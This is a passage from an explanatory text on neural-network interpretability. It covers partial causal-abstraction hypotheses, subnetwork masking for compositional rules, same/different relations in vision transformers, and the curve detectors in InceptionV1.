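A successful test locates a variable that controls the answer, but it doesn't explain how the model found the correct option or turned its position into a label. The benchmark's algorithm for multiple-choice questions explains little more. Its first step was only a table of correct positions, so it also leaves out the hard part, which is finding the correct option.

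For other variables, declaring the answers doesn't save much work. To test the carry on 47 + 28, the researcher has to list 75 and 65, the sums with and without it, which requires knowing what a carry does. Muratore and Mathis also admit that the answer lists in their experiments were easy to write. For a more abstract variable, such as whether a speaker is being sarcastic, nobody could list a few answers that cover most of what a model might output next.

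The method can also find spurious matches, as its inventors acknowledge. The control with false rules of addition would be easy to adapt. A researcher could posit a false rule that a swap moves the answer one place past the source's position, retrain the subspace, and check whether this rule scores as well as the original one.

### When a hypothesis fits only some inputs

An accuracy of 70% or 80% is hard to interpret, whether the expected answers come from an algorithm or a declaration. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that causal abstraction requires such an exact match that it is difficult to reason about partial explanations. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose finding out which inputs the hypothesis fits:

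1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find a promising alignment for the variable, for example with distributed alignment search.
3. Connect two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted outputs, then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to that group.

They tried this on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to evaluate

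(A and B) or C,

where A, B and C are comparisons between symbols in the input. They began with a hypothesis that named only the final answer. At one early location, the alignment scored 78%. The inputs fell into two groups, one in which "A and B" was always false and another in which it was always true.

This makes sense if the location carries only C. When "A and B" is false in both inputs, the answer equals C, so swapping C has the same effect as swapping the answer. When it is true in both, the answer is true whatever C is. The two swaps give different results only when the inputs differ in "A and B" and C is false in the source. If the three comparisons are independent and each is true half the time, this happens in 3/8 × 1/2, or about 19%, of cases, so the expected accuracy is about 81%, close to the measured 78%.

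The groups suggested "A and B" as a missing variable. Repeating the procedure on that variable separated out A. The model therefore appears to follow the formula as written rather than the logically equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)".

Li and colleagues also studied entity binding in Gemma, using ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" followed by a question about one of them. They hypothesized that the model finds the answer by the statement's position. Only 24% of the pairs were connected. The hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one but not for the others, a pattern that other researchers had already found by hand. On new inputs that a classifier placed in the good group, accuracy was 90% when the classifier used only the statement's position and 98% when it used features of the model's activations. The test on new inputs is important because the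 procedure picks the original group for its high accuracy.

Even high accuracy within a group may not support the hypothesis. An alignment in Llama for the language spoken in a city scored only 14.3% overall, but about 98% on swaps between English-speaking cities and about the same on swaps between Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so a subspace with no information about language could also pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the alignment doesn't represent language in general.

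### Proposing hypotheses automatically

In the logic task, the procedure recovered the formula step by step, but people still had to recognise what the groups had in common. One of the classifiers used the truth values of A, B and C, which the researchers knew because they had written the task. On an unfamiliar task, someone would have to think of such features first. Li and colleagues say their method depends on a chosen task and a candidate alignment, and that they have mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable. They leave a more automatic search for future work.

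Language-model agents might take over some of this work. The agents Khan and colleagues tested on InterpBench correctly named most of the components' roles, but they were labelling circuits that somebody had already found. Proposing a new variable for an ordinary language model is much harder. A library and a transport rule would at least be shorter to write than a complete algorithm.

Testing many proposals also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Asiaee treats this as a multiple-comparisons problem, in which testing more candidates requires stronger evidence. An agent that tried a thousand variables and reported the best one would need to retest that variable on new pairs, preferably alongside a few deliberately false rules.

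## Relations between shapes, and curves in photographs

When a language model answers the question about coconuts, the word "brown" has its own position in the prompt, and a researcher can swap the activations there. Nothing in an image corresponds to a word in this way. A 224 by 224 colour photograph enters a network as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, and no single number represents an object. A dog can appear anywhere in the picture and cover a few hundred pixels or most of them. A program can change "John" to "Mary" by replacing one token, but changing the dog to a cat requires redrawing thousands of pixels, including the shadow and the grass between the legs. The two images may then differ in unintended ways, and swapping activations between them would test those differences too.

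The correct answer can also be unclear. In a 2021 demonstration, researchers taped a piece of paper with the word "iPod" to an apple. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, classified the picture as an iPod with near certainty. The picture showed both an apple and the word, but the model had to choose a single label from a list. Offering more detailed captions as options made such answers much rarer, so the original labels were part of the problem.

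Researchers can avoid these problems by drawing their own images with a program. When the program draws two shapes, it can record what they are, where they are and whether they touch.

### Two rules in one puzzle

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used drawn shapes to test whether a network that has learned a task with two rules has a separate part for each rule or compares every image with a stored template that combines both. The network's mistakes don't settle the question, because a network that represents shape and colour separately could still label a blue circle red if it had learned that blue is very rare.

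The task is a puzzle with four images. In one version, three images show a shape inside another shape and in contact with it, and the fourth breaks at least one of these rules. The network turns each image into a list of 128 numbers, compares the lists in pairs, and picks the image least similar to the others. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Two other versions combine either "inside" or "contact" with a rule that the three matching images have the same number of shapes. That number can change from puzzle to puzzle.

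To look for the part that handles "inside", the researchers go through four steps:

1. Train a network on the full task until it is right more than 90% of the time.
2. Freeze its weights and learn a mask that sets some of them to zero, so that the remaining subnetwork solves puzzles in which only "inside" matters. A penalty for every weight kept makes the subnetwork small.
3. Test the subnetwork on puzzles whose odd image breaks only the "inside" rule, and on puzzles whose odd image breaks only the "contact" rule.
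4. Restore the other weights, remove the subnetwork instead, and repeat both tests.

The result of each test is

accuracy when the odd image breaks the target rule − accuracy when it breaks the other rule.

If the network handles the rules separately, this difference should be positive for the subnetwork and negative for the network without it. If the network has only a template for the combination, both differences should be near zero. Circuit probing also learns a mask, but it doesn't train the subnetwork to solve a task.

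### Which rules had their own weights

The main network was ResNet50, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. The researchers trained three copies on each version of the task. Eight of the nine copies were right at least 99.4% of the time. The ninth reached only 76% accuracy on inside and contact, so the researchers left it out.

They found a subnetwork that favoured its own rule in every case, but this was weak evidence, because masks trained on networks with random weights could also find subnetworks that computed one rule and not the other. However, removing such a subnetwork from a random ResNet50 reduced accuracy on everything to chance, so ablation can distinguish a subnetwork of a trained network from one that the mask selected from random weights.

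The table shows whether removing a rule's subnetwork harmed performance on that rule significantly more than on the other rule. Wide ResNet50 is a version of ResNet50 with more filters in each layer.

| Task | Rule | ResNet50 | Wide ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside and contact | Inside | No | No |
| Inside and contact | Contact | No | Yes |
| Inside and number | Inside | Yes | No |
| Inside and number | Number | Yes | No |
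| Number and contact | Number | No | No |
| Number and contact | Contact | Yes | Yes |

The three negative results for ResNet50 were also the three that did not differ significantly from those for random networks. Two come from the task that pairs inside and contact, which the paper uses to explain the method. Only two trained networks were left for that task, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. Lepori and colleagues conclude that many models handle at least some rules in separate subnetworks, and that most do not divide the task perfectly. The evidence is fairly good for contact, but for the other two rules it depends on the network and on which rule each is paired with.

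They suggest that ResNet50 computes contact in a small subnetwork and number more diffusely. The sizes of the subnetworks don't fit this description very well. In two of the three networks, the contact subnetwork contained 31% to 42% of the weights they searched, and the number subnetwork contained less than 3%, although they searched the whole network for number and only its last stage for contact. A few weights were therefore enough to solve the number puzzles, but removing them didn't particularly harm performance on number. The rest of the network may also be able to compare numbers of shapes, much as GPT-2's backup heads can copy a name.

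The choice of settings probably makes the results look somewhat better than they are. For each network and rule, the researchers tried up to 24 combinations of settings and kept the one with which the ablation best separated the rules on validation data. They then reused those settings on the random networks. Running a separate search for the random networks would have made the control fairer.

The researchers also tried a vision transformer, which treats small patches of an image as tokens. They trained it with 6 and 12 layers and a range of settings, but no version reached 90% on any task. The best scores were 46% on inside and contact, 54% on inside and number, and 86% on number and contact. Since the model had not learned the rules, there was no point in looking for subnetworks that compute them.

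### The same puzzle with sentences

Lepori and colleagues repeated the procedure on subject-verb agreement, using a small, four-layer version of BERT. In one set of puzzles, three of the four sentences have a singular subject and a singular verb, as in "the farmer near the parent is old". In the fourth, either the subject or the verb is plural. The two rules are therefore "the subject is singular" and "the verb is singular". Other puzzles use plural sentences, or reflexive pronouns and the nouns they refer to.

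BERT solved these puzzles almost perfectly. For rules about the subject, the reflexive pronoun and the noun the pronoun refers to, removing a rule's subnetwork harmed performance on that rule significantly more than on the other rule. This was not the case for the verb. The separation between rules was more reliable in networks pretrained on ordinary text. Pretraining ResNet50 on unlabelled drawings made no clear difference.

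Lepori and colleagues point out that a subnetwork for "the subject is singular" may only check the second word, since the subject is the second word of every sentence in this dataset. They don't consider this a problem, because they wanted to know whether the network keeps two computations separate, not how it carries out either one. Similarly, a subnetwork for "inside" could rely on any feature of the drawings that correlates with one shape being inside another.

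The method also requires the researcher to name the rules in advance, which Lepori and colleagues list as a limitation. Naming them is easy when the researcher has written the rules into the puzzle, but someone studying a classifier for photographs of dogs would not know which rules to train the masks on.

### Same or different

The vision transformer in *Break It Down* learned only from the puzzles. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) took vision transformers already trained on large collections of images and trained them further to judge whether two objects are the same.

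Even sameness can be hard to specify in a photograph. If Mary and Bob are reading the same book, they may be sharing one copy or holding separate copies. In the drawings, each object has one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and two objects are the same if they match in both. The program adds random variation to the colours, so the pixels of matching objects still differ, and a network cannot succeed by comparing single pixels.

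A harder task uses two pairs of objects. It is the same hierarchical equality task as the one for the handmade network with triangles and squares, except that the network must first find the objects in an image. Children under six struggle with tasks of this kind.

Vision transformers cut every image into a fixed grid of square patches, and an object would normally lie across several of them in an arbitrary way. The researchers instead placed each object inside one patch, or inside a block of exactly four, which let them swap activations at an object's patches just as others do at a word's tokens. But this means the network doesn't have to find where an object begins and ends, as it would in a photograph.

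The table shows how many images each model had trained on beforehand and how often it was right on new images. The photorealistic test uses two objects. Chance accuracy is 50% throughout.

| Earlier training | Images | Two objects | Two pairs | Photorealistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2 million | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% |
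| DINO | 1.28 million | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% |
| Masked images | 1.28 million | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% |
| None | none | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

### A perceptual and a relational stage

For two objects, the algorithm under test reads each object's shape and colour, compares the shapes and the colours, and outputs "same" if both match.

For each attention head, Lepori and colleagues first computed the share of an object's attention that goes to patches outside the object. In the first six of CLIP's twelve layers, which they call the perceptual stage, the heads mostly attend to patches within the same object. Attention from one object to the other then peaks in layer 6 (counting from 0), at the start of what they call the relational stage. On the task with two pairs, attention within a pair peaks in layer 5 and attention between the pairs peaks later, the same order in which a person would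 write the steps.

DINOv2 also showed two stages, and the model trained on ImageNet labels roughly did too. DINO and the model trained on masked images mixed both kinds of attention throughout. The researchers suspect that the amount of earlier training matters more than its type, but the models also differ in ways other than the number of images. As with the bracket networks, attention patterns alone are not enough evidence, so the researchers also intervened on the activations.

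They used distributed alignment search to look for separate subspaces for shape and colour. Suppose the base image contains an orange star and a brown star, so the correct answer is "different". The source image contains a brown object, and its correct answer is also "different". If swapping the colour subspace transfers only the brown colour to the orange star, both stars are brown and the model should answer "same". Copying the source's answer would give "different" instead.

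When objects covered four patches, the researchers shuffled the patches during training, so the top-right corner of one object might receive activations from the bottom-left corner of another. This can work only if each patch contains information about the whole object.

In CLIP and DINOv2, these swaps succeeded in the early layers for both shape and colour. In CLIP, they did no better than chance from layer 5 onwards, presumably because the network had already used the information. The other models separated shape and colour less clearly.

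In the test with two objects, every correct swap reverses the answer, so an intervention that always reversed the answer would also pass. To rule this out, the researchers copied activations from the source image's wrong object, whose shape or colour should not make the pair match. These swaps did no better than chance, which is good evidence that the subspaces carry the properties themselves. The test on two pairs is weaker, because copying the source's whole answer would also succeed about half the time.

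### How abstract the comparison is

A fully abstract comparison would work for any two lists of numbers, including those for colours the model has never seen. To test this, Lepori and colleagues replaced the contents of the colour subspace for both objects with new lists. The model should treat the colours as equal if the two lists are the same, and as different if they are not. They ran the same test for shape.

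They made the new lists in four ways. Adding the activations for two existing objects worked best, and averaging them worked fairly well. Drawing each number separately from the range of values seen in real objects had limited success, and completely random lists failed. CLIP's comparison therefore doesn't depend on having memorised particular objects, but it fails on arbitrary contents. One could not predict this limit from the written algorithm, which is only "compare the two colours".

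The task with two pairs allowed a further test, since the network has to judge each pair before it can compare the judgements. The researchers trained a linear probe to read off whether a pair matched. The probe also gives a direction in the activations for each judgement. To change a pair from "same" to "different", they added that direction to the activations of its objects:

new h = h + d(different).

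In layer 5 of CLIP, this reliably reversed the model's judgement of the pair. As a control, adding the direction for "same" to pairs that already matched had little effect. The direction worked across pairs with different shapes and colours, so CLIP seems to compute an intermediate variable for "this pair matches" that is independent of what the pair looks like.

The probe remained almost perfectly accurate in later layers, but the intervention soon stopped working. The intervention also worked in DINOv2, but much less well in the models with less pretraining, even though those models were right on 88% to 93% of the images with two pairs. They may judge pairs without using a single direction for "different", or they may store the judgement in a form that this intervention does not affect.

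### Training the stages into a network

Models that separated shape and colour more clearly also did better on new combinations of the two. Lepori and colleagues found this across six models, after training each on only 32 of the 256 possible objects. But most of the models with the clearest separation had trained on more images beforehand, which could explain both the separation and the better performance.

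A training experiment provides better evidence. The researchers trained vision transformers from scratch with two penalties added to the usual objective. One encouraged the network to keep shape and colour in separate parts of its activations in layer 3. The other encouraged attention heads to attend first within objects, then within pairs and, where there were two pairs, between the pairs. The table shows accuracy on familiar objects and on new combinations of familiar shapes and colours.

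| Added penalty | Two objects, familiar | Two objects, new | Two pairs, familiar | Two pairs, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 76.0% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6% | 86.1% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Attention in stages | 93.9% | 92.3% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Both | not reported | not reported | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either penalty was enough for the simple task, but the harder task needed both. This supports the researchers' view that a network can fail at either stage. The penalties specify much less than interchange intervention training does, because the network must still learn the comparison on its own. But the first penalty also uses labels for shape and colour that the ordinary training did not provide, so some of the improvement may come from the additional information.

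To test the models on more realistic scenes, Lepori and colleagues used 3D software to make 1,024 images of objects on a table in a sunlit room. The software rotated the objects at random, and some objects partly hid others. Without further training, CLIP was right 93.9% of the time. DINOv2 was at chance even though its attention still showed two stages, so the stages don't guarantee a correct answer. The researchers didn't repeat the swaps of shape and colour on these scenes, so the only evidence that CLIP runs the same algorithm there is its attention and its accuracy.

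### Curves in photographs

Some features of photographs are simple enough to define, and the best-known example is the curve. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an older convolutional network that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet. They argue that each neuron responds to curves facing a particular direction and that together the ten cover all directions.

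Radius and orientation describe an arc well enough for the rule to predict how a neuron will respond to a drawing of any arc. The neuron should respond most strongly at its preferred orientation and less as the arc rotates away from it. Radius, brightness, colour and texture should matter less than orientation. Nobody trained the network to detect curves, so the rule describes a variable that the researchers believe the network computes as a step towards labelling an image "clock" or "dog".

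Cammarata and colleagues separate several claims that people tend to combine when they call a neuron a curve detector. The neuron should respond to curves themselves rather than something that often appears with them, respond to many kinds of curves, and have no other important function. Each claim needs different evidence. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activate one neuron show clocks, so it could be a clock detector. The researchers traced its response back to the previous layer and found that the curves in these photographs caused it.

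Nick Cammarata also checked the neuron against human judgement. Without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded, he sorted more than 800 pieces of photographs into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. Almost all the strong responses were to curves. But strong responses are very rare, and most of the images he labelled as curves produced a weak response or none.

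Cammarata and colleagues measured how much the rare responses matter by multiplying the strength of each response by how often it occurs. A response of 1,000 in one image out of a thousand counts as much as a response of 1 in every image. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and this explanation has some support, since many of the images labelled as having no curve did contain a faint one. Cammarata found faint curves hard to judge after looking at hundreds of images because he began to see afterimages. Still, much of the remaining 45% could be responses to something else, and human labels are a poor way to measure how much if the neuron detects curves that people miss.

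Drawn arcs avoid this problem because the researcher knows their radius and orientation exactly. Some simple drawings produced responses 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. As predicted, each neuron responded to arcs with many different radii and a range of orientations. Drawn angles, which contain lines in the right directions but no curve, produced weaker responses that grew as the corner became rounder.

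In the same drawings, barely visible changes in radius or orientation could change a neuron's response by several standard deviations. The rule that the response falls gradually as the arc rotates would not predict such jumps.

### Curve detectors written by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then explained how the network builds these neurons. The first layers detect small edges. Later layers combine edges into lines, then lines into curves. A detector for an arch, for example, gives positive weights to a rising line on the left, a horizontal line at the top and a falling line on the right. The other detectors use roughly the same pattern, rotated. This repetition let the researchers describe a circuit with around 50,000 parameters fairly briefly.

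The researchers tested the description by building a network from it. One of them used a short program to set the weights of hundreds of artificial neurons over five layers, without looking at the trained weights. This program is a hypothesis about how an existing network works, unlike the program compiled into a transformer, which is known to be the algorithm that transformer runs.

The researchers then showed both networks the same drawn curves. The handwritten neurons responded approximately as the natural ones did across a range of radii and orientations. Since this match did not come from fitting the trained weights, it is strong evidence that combining lines in this way is enough to produce the main behaviour.

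The comparison covers the two properties the researchers had written down. Unlike the original detectors, the handwritten ones did not work across different colours and textures, so they would be poor replacements in photographs. Like ARC's handmade network, they don't show that the description accounts for everything in the trained neurons.

### Features nobody would have listed

People had good reason to expect curve detectors, since neuroscientists had already found them in animals. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, by contrast, describes a feature of InceptionV1 that its discoverers had not expected. Fifteen neurons respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, such as where a furry animal stands in front of a blurred background. The researchers found them by systematically examining the neurons in the early layers. A researcher who began with a written algorithm for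 recognising animals would probably not have included a variable for this feature.

Even the list of curve detectors was incomplete. The ten neurons leave gaps between some orientations, and InceptionV1 also has neurons that respond to curves in two different directions. Researchers later trained sparse autoencoders on the network and found additional curve detectors that no single neuron represents, which filled some of the gaps. The autoencoders also split some neurons with several unrelated functions into simpler features.

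Hypotheses from neuroscience can mislead as well. People easily see a row of separate line segments as one long contour, and earlier explanations relied on connections within a layer, repeated processing or feedback from later layers. Doshi (2025) reports that feedforward convolutional networks, trained first on ImageNet and then on contour detection, can learn to detect contours in a human-like way without any of these mechanisms. Testing the networks only for those mechanisms would have missed this ability.

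### From a curve to a dog

Variables closer to the final categories are harder to name. One layer after the curve detectors, Cammarata and colleagues found a neuron that appeared to detect upward-facing curves but also responded at two other angles. Photographs suggested that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. They regard the choice between "curve" and "cup" as a judgement call. A program can draw arcs of every radius to test the "curve" label, but someone has to decide what counts as a cup before the "cup" label can be tested.

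Researchers have found a few larger parts of the computation that recognises animals. InceptionV1 contains a detector for heads and necks that face right, and without it the network misclassifies animals that face right. This is causal evidence for one step, but it doesn't explain how the network recognises a dog whose head is outside the picture, or how it tells a husky from a wolf.

It is also unclear whether one description could cover many categories. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that circuits for different categories shared from under 1% to over 99% of their parts. It proposes that the full network handles competing paths by having some inhibit others, but this is still a hypothesis.

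A model can answer correctly even when researchers have looked for the variable it uses and not found it. CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which part of the city. Researchers who examined its neurons found none for San Francisco, and the model did not appear to combine "California" with "city" either.
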